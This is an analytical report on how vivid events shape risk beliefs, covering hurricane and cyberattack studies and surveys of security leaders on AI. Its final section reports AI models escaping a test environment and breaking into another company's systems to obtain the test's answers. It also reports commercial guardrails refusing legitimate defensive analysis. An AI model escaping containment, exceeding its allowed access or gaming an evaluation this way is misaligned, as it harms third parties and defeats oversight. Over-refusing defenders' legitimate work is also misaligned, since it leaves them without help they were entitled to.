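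Dessaint and Matray used companies' cash holdings as a sign of managers' fear, which company accounts don't record. Companies hold cash partly as protection against sudden costs, so a manager who comes to fear a disaster should want more of it. They measured how cash changed at the neighboring companies and subtracted the change at distant companies over the same quarters, to remove the effect of anything that affected all of them at once, such as a recession. They also searched the companies' reports to regulators for mentions of hurricane risk.

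| Time since the hurricane | Extra cash at neighboring companies, as % of assets | Extra chance of mentioning hurricane risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 2 quarters | 1.16 | 0.81 |
| 3 quarters | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 4 quarters | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 6 quarters | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 8 quarters | 0.29 | −0.21 |

The extra cash peaked at about 1.1% of assets, or $15 million for an average company. After two years, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The neighboring companies had already held about 0.3 percentage points more than usual in the year before the storm. That difference was also within the range of chance, but it means the storm itself may have added closer to 0.9 points. The effect disappeared when Dessaint and Matray randomly shuffled the hurricane dates.

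Mentions of hurricane risk peaked at about 2.1%, which was 62% above their normal rate of 1.3%. Most companies never mentioned hurricanes, but those that did added about three times as much cash as other neighboring companies, which suggests that managers were hoarding money because of storms. Both the mentions and the added cash peaked between May and July of the following year, around the start of the next hurricane season.

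Companies almost stopped responding by the third nearby storm. In an estimate that also controlled for companies' ages, cash rose by 2.1 points after the first storm that passed nearby, 1.9 points after the second, and practically nothing from the third on. This fits the idea that a shock has less effect once it is familiar, though one might have expected the response to fade more gradually.

### Could the managers have been right?

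If the managers had simply been learning how common hurricanes were, they should have kept the extra cash much longer than they did. Dessaint and Matray considered a manager who starts with an estimate of 6% a year, about the true chance for the neighboring companies, and is unsure of it by about 3 points. One storm should raise that estimate to roughly 7.5%. A year without a storm should then lower it only to 7.41%, because a quiet year is expected when the risk is that low. At this rate, undoing half of the rise would take more than eight quiet years, but the companies' extra cash was gone in 21 months. A manager who had never thought about hurricanes and then discovered them should have kept the extra cash for good.

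The storm doesn't appear to have affected the neighbors through the local economy. Effects such as new rebuilding work or weaker local banks would have made holding more cash sensible, but the neighbors' sales didn't rise, their investment didn't fall, and local banks lent more after the storm. Share prices fell by 0.8% in the disaster zone and barely moved in the neighborhood.

Dessaint and Matray then looked at companies too far from the latest hurricane for its effect on the local economy to matter. These 614 companies had been badly hurt by a hurricane at some point and were, on average, 444 miles from the latest one. They also raised their cash holdings, by about 0.7 points. US companies in places with frequent earthquakes raised theirs after violent earthquakes in other countries. An earthquake abroad is no evidence about earthquake risk in the US, so this response is hard to explain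 by anything but salience.

It is less certain how much managers overestimated the danger. A hurricane cost the average company it struck about $14 million, so a neighbor with a 6% chance of being hit next had an expected loss of only about $0.8 million. Dessaint and Matray compared this with the $15 million of extra cash and concluded that managers had greatly exaggerated the danger. But a company needs about $14 million in cash to absorb a loss of that size without borrowing, however unlikely the loss is. It also keeps the cash if no storm comes. By the study's figures, holding the average increase of $11 million for a year cost about $0.4 million in lost interest.

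The better evidence of a mistake comes from investors and from the timing. Investors valued an extra dollar of cash at a neighboring company 29 cents lower than one at a distant company, which suggests they thought it wasteful. The risk was the same two years after the storm as in the first spring, so the company can't have been right to hold so much more cash that spring than two years later. If the higher amount was right, managers normally neglect hurricane risk, and the storm corrected that for a few months.

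Large companies reacted less than small ones. Dessaint and Matray attributed this partly to easier access to credit and partly to collective decision-making, which they measured rather crudely by counting how often a company's filings used the word "committee".

### When a near hit reassures

Near hits can also make people complacent. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that people often count a narrow escape as a success and take more risk afterward. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people become more careful if they see the escape as a disaster that almost happened, but relax if they see it as a disaster that did not happen.

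Managers near a hurricane saw wrecked towns, so their near hit frightened them. Computer attacks give companies both frightening and reassuring near hits. A breach at a competitor is frightening, like a hurricane that strikes nearby. If an accountant happens to notice a fraudulent invoice an hour before payment, the directors may conclude that their controls work. That is a poor inference if the accountant was just lucky. A company with many such escapes could come to underrate attackers, and one that mostly reads about its competitors' disasters could overrate them.

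### Bankers, fund managers and Hurricane Sandy

Vivid events seem to influence even banks, which price risk for a living and usually have several people share a large lending decision. *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, examined US corporate loans from 1987 to 2017 and 40 major disasters. After a disaster, banks charged more to borrowers that earned over half their sales in undamaged counties next to the disaster area. Their margin over the benchmark interest rate was 6% higher than that of remote companies, a difference of 0.13 percentage points, or $130,000 a year on a $100 million loan.

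The surcharge faded within a year. It was larger after disasters with heavy news coverage and when the loan officer lived in the affected state, though neither factor affects the borrower's risk of being hit next. It was also larger when a few banks held most of the loan. Huang and colleagues suggested that lenders in a larger group may dampen one another's biases. But a bank with a bigger share of a loan has more to lose, so it might charge more even if it exaggerated the danger no more than other banks did.

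*Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared fund managers based in a disaster region with distant managers to test whose reaction was right. The nearby managers cut their holdings of local companies much more. Better local information doesn't seem to explain the cuts, because after hurricanes and tornadoes, an investor who bet against the nearby managers would have made money over the next two years. The difference between the two groups also shrank with time. *How Professional Money Managers Can Assess Climate Risk More Judiciously* (Alok, 2025) reported that managers who had been through earlier disasters reacted less strongly. Companies similarly stopped hoarding cash after their second storm.

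In *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, Fich and Xu (2025) analyzed 357,649 votes on environmental proposals and found that funds in areas recently hit by a hurricane became more likely to support them, even at companies the storm had not affected. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the funds had previously given environmental risks enough weight.

There is evidence that options investors underestimated how much hurricanes would move share prices until one hit New York. Kruttli, Roth Tran and Watugala (2024), in *Pricing Poseidon*, studied stock options, whose prices reveal how much investors expect a share price to swing. When a hurricane hit the region where a company had its premises, the expected swings grew by up to 18%, but the actual swings grew by more, and investors took about six weeks to catch up. This underreaction mostly disappeared for hurricanes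 after Sandy, which hit New York in 2012 and closed the stock exchange for two days.

Investors could have learned this from Katrina, the most damaging hurricane before Sandy, but Kruttli and colleagues found no such improvement after it. Katrina struck Louisiana, far from most fund managers, while Sandy struck the region where many of them worked. The improvement after Sandy was also largest in the first year. Closeness and recency mattered more than the amount of information, which looks like salience rather than learning. Yet the added attention made prices more accurate, because investors had been paying too little before. Other changes in the options market after 2012 could have contributed, although the result held when Kruttli and colleagues allowed for growing public concern about climate change.

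Evidence that an attack's salience changed a belief doesn't show that the belief became less accurate. A board that had never considered AI-written fraud might judge the risk more accurately after a scare, while one that already took the threat seriously would probably overestimate it.

### What breached companies did

In late 2013, intruders stole the personal information of about 70 million customers of the retailer Target. On the day it disclosed the theft, Target also announced security improvements costing $100 million. Its directors may have panicked, or they may have made improvements that were years overdue. The same uncertainty applies to every company that changes course after a breach, because a breach, unlike a nearby hurricane, can reveal that the company was in more danger than it thought.

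Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, approached the problem by asking what a company that already knew everything about its risks would do. They set out the model most fully in an earlier draft, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018). A successful hack costs the company C. The company can reduce the chance of a hack to p by spending A/p on protection, so halving the chance doubles the bill and no budget can bring it to zero. The total cost is

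p × C + A / p,

which is lowest when p = √(A/C).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hack costs $10 million (C) and A is $100,000. The company does best to spend $1 million on protection and accept a 10% chance of a hack. If hackers then get in, that doesn't change A or C, and the company had already allowed for the risk, so it should pay for the damage and keep spending $1 million. Only a company too short of money to repair the damage would have to change its plans. If a company with enough money changes its policies anyway, the company or its customers must have revised their view of the risk.

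The same arithmetic gives another reason why a larger security budget is weak evidence about the offense-defense balance. If the company learns from the hack that a breach costs $40 million, it should double its spending to $2 million. It should also spend $2 million if it learns instead that protection is four times as expensive as it had thought, so that A is $400,000. Only the second lesson is about how hard it is to defend, and an outsider who sees the budget double can't tell which one the company learned.

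Kamiya and colleagues identified 307 successful attacks on 224 listed US companies between 2005 and 2017. In each case, outsiders stole personal information, which state laws generally require companies to disclose. The researchers had no data on failed attacks. About one company in 200 suffered a successful attack in a given year.

Share prices fell by an average of 0.8% in the three days around the announcement of an attack, a loss of about $495 million in market value per attack. The average fall was 1.1% when the thieves took financial information, such as card numbers. When they took only other data, the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Breaking into a network for email addresses can take as much skill as breaking in for card numbers, so investors may have cared more about the cost of a breach than about what it implied about how easy attacks are. But the samples were small,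 and the difference between the two averages could be due to chance.

In a 2020 presentation of the study (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues), the economists put the combined loss of market value from 75 attacks at $104 billion, and attributed only about 1% of it to direct costs such as investigations and fines. The 1% figure is too low, for two reasons. The 75 were attacks after which the share price fell, and some of those prices would have fallen anyway. The economists also had direct-cost figures for only 21 of the attacks and counted the others as zero. Even among those 21, direct costs were just 6.5% of the $24 billion lost. Investors apparently expected further harm, and sales growth at the breached companies did fall by about 3 percentage points compared with similar companies.

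The breached companies also changed how they managed risk and paid their chief executives. The figures below compare companies that lost financial information with similar companies in the same industry that had not been breached.

| Change at breached companies, in percentage points | Year of the attack | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board explicitly monitors company-wide risk | +16 | +17 | +29 |
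| Bonus, as a share of the chief executive's pay | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Restricted stock, as a share of pay | +8 | +10 | +11 |
| Stock options, as a share of pay | −4 | −7 | −9 |

Chief executives' total pay did not change measurably, but boards shifted its makeup from stock options toward restricted stock, which reduced the incentive to take risks. Options encourage risk-taking because they pay off when the share price rises and can't be worth less than nothing when it falls, whereas restricted stock loses value along with the share price.

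### Bias or overdue correction?

Most of these changes grew over three years, whereas the extra cash that companies built up after a nearby hurricane was gone within two. This suggests that companies were learning rather than just reacting to a vivid event. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can spend down its cash in a quarter but seldom abolishes a board committee, even after the concern that led to it has faded.

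Some boards also appear to have been neglecting the risk. Other things being equal, companies with a risk committee were less likely to suffer a successful attack. After successful attacks, share prices fell by about 4 percentage points less at companies whose boards already monitored risk, though this estimate, from about 150 attacks, is only weakly significant. A board that starts monitoring risk after a breach may just be catching up with better-run competitors.

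*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) used security ratings of listed companies and found that managers were aware of their risks and often acted before any breach. Some strengthened their defenses, while others bought insurance or set aside cash. Such companies would learn less from a breach, and a large change of course at one of them would be more suspicious.

Kamiya and colleagues concluded that companies learned from attacks, but they used "learned" broadly. In the 2018 draft they wrote that a company's new view of its risk might be rational or might be an overreaction caused by the availability heuristic, and either would produce the changes they found. They would have needed to know the true risk to tell which it was. Dessaint and Matray knew that the risk of hurricanes had not changed, but nobody knows how likely a given company was to be hacked, either before or after an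 attack. Some of the changes may not reflect beliefs about risk. A board facing angry shareholders has reason to cut the chief executive's bonus whether or not it expects another attack.

Breached companies most likely mainly corrected their view of themselves, though fear influenced them to an unknown degree. The attacks also predate capable AI, so we can't tell from the companies' reactions how a board's view of AI would change.

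### When the victim is a competitor

Competitors of a breached company have had a near hit, so they allow a closer comparison with the hurricane study. Kamiya and colleagues found that competitors' share prices fell too, by about 0.4% in three days and 0.9% in eleven. Investors evidently treated one company's breach as news about others, which can be reasonable because competitors often buy the same software and attract the same criminals. Haislip, Kolev and colleagues (2019) also studied industry peers, auditors and insurers, and argued that a breach should count as an event for all of them.

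*Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* (Garg, 2020) reports that attacked companies raised their cash from 23% of assets to almost 27% and kept it high for years. That is more than three times the increase among companies near hurricanes, and it lasted much longer, which is consistent with the attacked companies having learned something. Companies similar to the victim in industry and location also raised their cash.

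Why peers respond to an attack depends on what they share with the victim. A furniture maker across the street from a breached bank learns almost nothing from the breach, though its executives may know someone at the bank. If the furniture maker also hoards cash, it is behaving like the companies that raised cash after foreign earthquakes. The clearest evidence that salience drove the response would be that it faded among such neighbors within a year or two. Garg found that the response persisted at the victims, but this doesn't show why their peers responded.

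Companies' disclosures after a competitor's breach are an even less reliable guide to their beliefs. NC State's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts* describes an experiment in which participants judged a company as a possible investment after a competitor's breach. The company fared best if it had described, both before and after the breach, its efforts to manage security risks. Managers who know this will write more about security after a competitor is breached, whatever they think of the danger.

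A company can hold more cash because it fears lawsuits, or reorganize its board to satisfy shareholders, without its leaders forming any view on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers have to ask the leaders to find out what they think about that.

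## What security leaders say about AI in surveys

Security companies and consulting firms regularly ask hundreds of leaders whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, something researchers can't learn from cash balances or pay contracts. In most of these surveys, more people chose attackers than defenders. But the results vary too much to establish how alarmed security leaders are, and the largest differences are between surveys conducted only weeks or months apart. The surveys also provide little evidence about whether being attacked changes leaders' minds, because publishers mostly break down the results by industry and region.

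### Which side leaders think AI helps

In a survey of 199 business and security leaders for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024*, 55.9% expected generative AI to give attackers the overall advantage over the next two years, 35.1% expected the two sides to remain balanced, and 8.9% expected it to favor defenders.

Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, has run several surveys with similar questions about whether AI favors attackers or defenders. In *The CISO Report* (2023), 70% of 350 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for digital security, thought AI gave attackers the advantage. *State of Security 2024* (2024), based on a later survey of 1,650 security executives, reported an almost even split, with 45% choosing attackers and 43% defenders. In *The path to digital resilience starts with your board* (2025), which used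 answers from mid-2024, the share choosing attackers was 53%. In *Ally or Adversary*, Splunk interpreted the drop from 70% to 53% as a sign of growing confidence in AI as a defensive tool, but the share had risen from 45% to 53% between the last two of these surveys.

CyberEdge Group's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Security Teams the Upper Hand* (2024) reports that, among 1,200 security managers and staff, 50% more expected AI to favor security teams than expected it to favor attackers. The most recent figures come from a 2026 survey of 500 CISOs by Kai, which sells AI agents for defense. In that survey, 63% thought attackers had the advantage and 18% thought defenders did, according to Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*.

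| Survey and backers | When | Who answered | What they judged | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 2023 | 350 CISOs | Which side generative AI gives an advantage | 70% | 17% |
| World Economic Forum, with the consulting firm Accenture | June–October 2023 | 199 business and security leaders | Which side generative AI will give the advantage within two years | 55.9% | 8.9% |
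| CyberEdge Group, with 18 sponsors, mostly security vendors | November 2023 | 1,200 security managers and staff | Which side AI will benefit more | Fewer than chose defenders | 50% more than chose attackers |
| Splunk | December 2023–January 2024 | 1,650 security executives | Which side generative AI will benefit most | 45% | 43% |
| Splunk | June–July 2024 | 500 CISOs | Which side AI will give a slight or significant advantage | 53% | About 25% |
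| Kai | 2026 | 500 CISOs | Which side has the advantage now | 63% | 18% |

Many respondents chose neither side. Among those who picked one, the share who chose attackers was 86% in the World Economic Forum survey, 80% in Splunk's first survey, 51% and 68% in its next two, 78% in Kai's, and 40% in CyberEdge's. The widest gap, 86% against 40%, is between a survey that closed in October 2023 and one that took place the following month. The balance between attackers and defenders is unlikely to have shifted that much in so short a time, and the gap is too large for chance to explain. If method alone can produce a difference of 46 percentage points, a change of 10 or 20 points between two publishers' surveys is no evidence of a trend.

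### Why the answers differ so much

Part of the explanation is that the surveys asked different things. According to Campus Technology, Kai found that 63% of CISOs believe attackers "currently hold the advantage". But SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* reports them as saying that attackers have the advantage "because of AI". A CISO who thinks attackers have been ahead for thirty years, and that AI has narrowed their lead, would agree with the first statement and reject the second. In the survey behind Help Net Security's *Attackers are moving at machine speed, defenders are still in meetings*, security professionals agreed that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders. This is a third claim, because the side that adopts a tool first doesn't necessarily gain more from it.

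The answers a survey offers also affect its results. If the World Economic Forum had not offered "remain balanced", and the people who chose it had split evenly between attackers and defenders, the share choosing attackers would have been 73% instead of 56%, even though no one's opinion had changed. That difference is as large as the drop between Splunk's two surveys of CISOs.

Questions about one side at a time are even less informative. In CyberEdge's survey, 97% agreed that AI would benefit security teams and 96% agreed that it would benefit attackers. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of security leaders say AI is significantly increasing the number of threats they face, and 96% say defensive AI significantly improves their capabilities. These two figures don't show which side is gaining, and both are useful advertising for Darktrace, which sells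 AI defenses.

Wording affects the answers even to factual questions. BCG, a consulting firm, found that only 7% of companies had deployed AI-enabled defense tools. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organizations have adopted AI for cybersecurity, and Splunk reported in 2024 that 91% of security teams used public generative AI tools. All three could be accurate, since pasting a suspicious email into a chatbot is very different from letting software guard a network. "Advantage" is vaguer than "use", so its meaning probably varies at least as much between respondents.

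The surveys also reached different people. CyberEdge included staff who run security systems day to day, and only at organizations with at least 500 employees, while the World Economic Forum surveyed security chiefs, chief executives and board members from 49 countries. Someone who uses AI daily to sort alerts knows what it does for defenders but has to imagine what it does for attackers, while a chief executive may have to imagine both, based partly on news coverage.

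CISOs have interests of their own, as generals and airmen did. In Splunk's 2024 survey, 29% of CISOs thought their budget was enough to meet their security goals, compared with 41% of board members. A CISO who wants a bigger budget has a reason to say that attackers are ahead, though saying so in an anonymous survey would do little to help them get one.

### What sponsors stand to gain

Nearly every publisher of these surveys sells security products or advice. A seller of AI defenses has reason to say both that attackers are dangerous and that AI can stop them. CyberEdge's sponsors included Cloudflare, Google Cloud and Proofpoint, and its headline was optimistic. Kai's findings were pessimistic, and it concluded that companies should learn to trust automated defense. We therefore can't correct for sponsorship by adjusting all the numbers in one direction.

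A sponsor probably influences a survey mostly by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. BCG paired the 60% of companies that believed AI had been used against them with the 7% that had AI defenses, and advised companies to "meet autonomy with autonomy". It could instead have led with the 5% that had significantly raised their security budgets because of AI, a figure that suggests most leaders were not alarmed enough to pay for more protection.

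Companies with something to sell aren't the only ones that think AI helps attackers. The credit-rating firm Moody's expected generative AI to favor attackers over the short to medium term, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Companies that believe AI attacked them

BCG surveyed 500 senior leaders and reported that 60% of companies "believe they experienced" an AI-powered attack in the past year, but elsewhere wrote that they "may have faced" one. This caution is justified because victims usually have to guess whether AI was involved, and the evidence that would settle it stays on the attacker's computer. The 60% therefore measures belief, much like the answers about who has the advantage.

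Such a figure can rise even if attackers use AI no more than before. In an invented example, AI plays a part in 20% of attacks, and 90% of the victims of those attacks suspect it. Half of the victims of the other attacks also suspect AI.

| | Attacks that used AI | Victims of other attacks who suspect AI | All victims who report an AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 50% | 58% |
| Attackers use AI twice as often | 40% | 50% | 66% |
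| News stories make victims more suspicious | 20% | 60% | 66% |

A survey would show the share of victims who blame AI rising from 58% to 66% whether attackers had doubled their use of AI or victims had only read more about it. In the first row, 40 of every 58 victims who blame AI are wrong.

The 60% could also be too low. If criminals use AI to write 1% of fraudulent emails, a company that receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year will almost certainly receive at least one written with AI. A leader who counts every such email as an attack should answer "yes", while one who counts only successful break-ins may correctly answer "no".

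People also notice some AI-written messages more than others. Mandy Andress, CISO of the data analysis firm Elastic, said in 2025 that attackers "moved first and have the edge", and pointed to phishing and deepfakes that were "incredibly convincing and hard to catch" (Claims Journal, 2025). She may well be right, but nobody notices the clumsy AI-written emails that a filter deletes, so the examples security leaders remember will make attackers' AI look better than it is.

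In Splunk's *State of Security 2024*, respondents named AI-powered attacks as their greatest concern, at 36%, but the incidents they had experienced most often were data breaches (52%) and business email compromise (49%), in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier. Splunk concluded that their fears were "sometimes misplaced", but these categories overlap. If a criminal uses a chatbot to impersonate a supplier, the victim will probably record the incident as email compromise, not as an AI-powered attack.

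### Whether alarm rose with attacks

In Splunk's surveys, CISOs became less likely to think AI favored attackers as disruptive attacks became more common. The share who said their organization had suffered disruptive attacks more than once in the past year rose from 47% in 2023 to 82% in mid-2024, while the share who thought AI favored attackers fell from 70% to 53%. If attacks made leaders believe that AI favors attackers, the second share should have risen too.

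This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the salience account. Splunk questioned different CISOs each time and seems to have changed the answer choices, from "several times" to "many times", so part of the reported rise in attacks may come from these changes. Most of the attacks may also have been unrelated to AI. And people may get used to attacks, just as companies near hurricanes had almost stopped reacting by the third storm.

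Early alarm about AI may have come from the news rather than from being attacked. Splunk wrote in 2023 that many CISOs' concerns were "still theoretical, driven by media reports" and researchers' demonstrations, and that it had not yet seen extensive use of generative AI in real attacks. Vivid stories can draw attention to a danger before it has harmed anyone, as they did with bombers before 1914. The CISOs may still have been right to worry, because they were predicting what AI would do, and by 2026 tests had shown that it could break into computers very well.

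The World Economic Forum's later surveys show a change in what leaders worry about most.

| Greatest concern about generative AI | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' growing abilities | 46% | 47% | 29% |
| Data leaks through generative AI | 20% | 22% | 34% |

Concern about attackers fell by more than a third between the last two editions, although attackers had not become less capable and most leaders saw attacks increasing. In the World Economic Forum's *Understanding complexity in cyberspace*, part of the 2025 edition, 72% of respondents said cyber risks were rising. In the 2026 edition, 77% reported more fraud and phishing, and 73% said that they or someone in their network had personally fallen victim to online fraud.

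That doesn't mean leaders had become less worried about attackers, because respondents could name only one greatest concern. A leader whose worry about attackers hadn't changed would drop out of the first row if leaks came to worry them slightly more. Worrying about leaks also doesn't imply a view on the offense-defense balance, since an employee can expose customer records without an attacker's involvement by pasting them into a chatbot.

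The change most likely happened because companies had started using AI widely themselves. Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 650 CISOs in July and August 2025. Of those using generative AI, 85% named data leaks as the largest risk, compared with 71% of those not using it. People seem to worry about what they deal with every day. Daily use may keep the risk on their minds, but it may equally teach them about it, because someone who runs an AI system has seen what employees type into it.

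### Victims compared with everyone else

The most useful comparison would be between leaders whose organizations had recently been attacked and leaders whose organizations had not. Splunk instead breaks down opinion about AI by region and industry, which is a poor substitute, and those breakdowns show no consistent pattern.

| Survey | Group | Hit by ransomware | Opinion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
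| 2023 | Asia-Pacific | 64%, with serious effects | 24% expect it to favor defenders |
| 2023 | North America | 53%, with serious effects | 12% expect it to favor defenders |
| 2023 | Western Europe | 38%, with serious effects | 17% expect it to favor defenders |
| Winter 2023–24 | Healthcare | 56% (all industries: 45%) | 52% expect it to favor attackers (all industries: 45%) |
| Mid-2024 | Financial services | 65% (all industries: 48%) | 44% expect it to favor defenders (all industries: 25%) |

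Hospitals, banks and insurers all suffered more ransomware than average, but hospitals were pessimistic about AI while banks and insurers were optimistic. Resources may explain the difference better than attacks do. Financial companies spent an average of $105 million a year on security, compared with $75 million across all industries, and their boards were about twice as likely to report that their security teams used generative AI. In healthcare, 31% of organizations took months to detect an intruder, compared with 19% overall. Leaders would hold roughly these opinions if they judged AI by their own organization's ability to use it and to respond quickly.

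Group averages can also hide the effect of an attack. Suppose that, as in Splunk's figures, 65 of 100 financial companies have suffered ransomware and 44 expect AI to favor defenders. Those 44 could include all 35 companies that escaped ransomware and only 9 of the 65 victims. Ransomware would then be strongly associated with pessimism, even though the industry as a whole looked both heavily attacked and hopeful.

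Publishers could use answers they already have to check whether attacked organizations view AI differently. In the World Economic Forum's 2024 survey, 29% of organizations, or about 58 of 199, had suffered a material incident in the past year. With so few victims, their opinions would have to differ from everyone else's by about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance. Almost every CISO in Splunk's mid-2024 survey reported a disruptive attack, leaving only about 30 for comparison, but roughly half reported ransomware. Comparing that half with the rest could reveal a smaller difference, of about 9 points.

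Researchers would do better to base the comparison on events that don't depend on the victim's guess about AI, such as ransomware or a data theft that the law required the company to disclose. They should not rely on who reports an AI-enabled attack, because a CISO who already believes that AI favors attackers is more likely to see AI behind a break-in. The belief would then be a cause of the reported attack rather than a result of it.

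Even then, a difference between victims and others would not show that attacks change beliefs. Companies with weak defenses suffer more attacks, and their CISOs have good reason to think attackers are ahead even before an attack. In Kai's survey, 60% of organizations took more than a week to fix a critical flaw, which suggests that such weaknesses are common. In SecurityInfoWatch's account of the survey, 89% called their organization prepared for AI-driven attacks, so at least 52% must have said both that they were prepared and that attackers had the advantage. This suggests that leaders judge their own company separately from the world at large, so survey questions should cover each separately.

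Repeat interviews would deal with the problem of weak defenses, because each person's later answer would be compared with their own earlier one. Researchers could ask 1,000 CISOs for the probability that AI has shifted the balance toward attackers, then ask them again a year later. At the World Economic Forum's rate, about 290 would have suffered a serious incident in between. Even if individual answers typically drifted by 20 points for unrelated reasons, the study could measure the difference between victims and others to within about 3 points.

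At the invented breach rates used earlier, one year's experience could justify a gap of at most about 13 points between victims and people who had no breach that year. If victims moved 30 points further than everyone else, they would be reacting to more than the fact that they were breached, and researchers would need to check whether they had learned something specific about how the attackers used AI.

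The interviewers would have to follow people who changed jobs. Some companies replace their CISO after a serious breach, and interviewers who lost touch with those CISOs would miss many of the people an attack had affected most.

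## What organizations said before and after AI-enabled attacks on them

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. Both companies had published their views on AI, attack and defense that April, so we can compare what each said before and after the breach, which anonymous surveys don't allow. Neither concluded that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage. Each recommended the same remedy it had before, one that suited its business, though each also admitted that something had surprised it.

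### Hugging Face found a new reason for an old remedy

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) appeared soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. It argued that open models narrow the capability gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders tools that only a few rich organizations would otherwise have. It recommended that organizations with sensitive data run open models on their own computers, and warned against AI agents that act with almost no human control.

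Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who had attacked it. The disclosure described a different "asymmetry problem". The security team first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

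In April, the concern was that defenders might lack access to powerful models. In July, Hugging Face's team had access, but guardrails stopped the models from helping. The company wrote that it had not anticipated this, so it did learn something from the attack. Open models are one way to solve the problem, but a provider can also verify its customers and relax the guardrails for defenders, as OpenAI soon did for Hugging Face. Hugging Face pointed out that using an open model also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, on the company's own computers.

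Most of Hugging Face's immediate changes addressed its own weaknesses. It closed the flaws that had let the intruders in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its controls. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. These repairs made sense whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise argued that the lasting lessons were old ones, and that the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and autonomy.

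### The attacker turned out to be someone else

Hugging Face had assumed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted open-weight one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that the company had probably caught the attack before the humans who started it got involved. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability.

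On July 16, the breach looked like evidence that criminals could already run such an attack with AI. By July 21, it was evidence of what a leading laboratory's models could do with fewer safeguards, and one of those models was unreleased, so criminals did not have it. Anyone who had raised their estimate of the criminal threat because of the first account should have lowered it somewhat after the second, and worried more about how laboratories run their tests.

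Delangue's conclusion barely changed after OpenAI came forward. Beforehand, he said that defenders needed open models because attackers ignore guardrails. Afterward, in a comment that OpenAI published with its own statement, he said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires openness and broad access for defenders. He had some reason to keep his view, since the problem with commercial guardrails was the same regardless of who had attacked. But he also treated the attacker's identity, the most surprising fact about the case, as confirmation.

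His claims also became stronger. The July 16 disclosure stated that it was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. In the August 2 interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue called open models the only way for defenders to protect themselves against such attacks. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that the danger was asymmetry, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). If salience alone had driven the company's position, we would expect it to have softened as the shock faded. But a public campaign can grow while private alarm fades, and the claims may have become stronger partly because a chief executive on television speaks more freely than a security team writing up an incident.

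Delangue was fairly optimistic about the offense-defense balance. He told CBS News that the world is usually safer when attackers and defenders have similar capabilities, and that AI was an opportunity to fix many security problems, including his own company's bugs. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers can gain even when both sides improve equally, which is a reason to doubt the first claim.

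According to 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, published on a Chinese financial news site, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote in the *Financial Times* on September 10 that the models had never judged deception or intrusion to be unacceptable. He wrote that containment and guardrails could not make up for this indefinitely, and announced a new team to work on the safety of open models, including their use in cybersecurity. This changed what the company works on, though it had already raised a similar concern in April, when it warned about agents without human control.

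### OpenAI admitted a mistake but kept its forecast

Before the breach, OpenAI wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it was "confident that advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense." That shift depended on getting powerful models to trusted defenders before criminals had equivalents. The plan proposed to do this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives security professionals less restricted models after checking who they are. In discussing OpenAI's own security, the plan named theft, leaks, unauthorized copying and disloyal insiders as threats, but it did not mention a model attacking another company during a test.

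After the breach, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its research. It deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. It promised stronger protections during tests, and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI had evidently changed its view of its own weaknesses. It was a victim of the attack as well as its source, because its models had broken through its own defenses before anyone else's.

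Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the clearest admission. He wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models." He still thought AI might give defenders a fundamental advantage. In April, OpenAI had been "confident" that AI "can" help defense more than offense, while Brockman wrote that it "may". This could mean that OpenAI had become less sure, but the evidence is weak because the difference in wording is small and the April text is a company plan, while Brockman's is a personal blog post.

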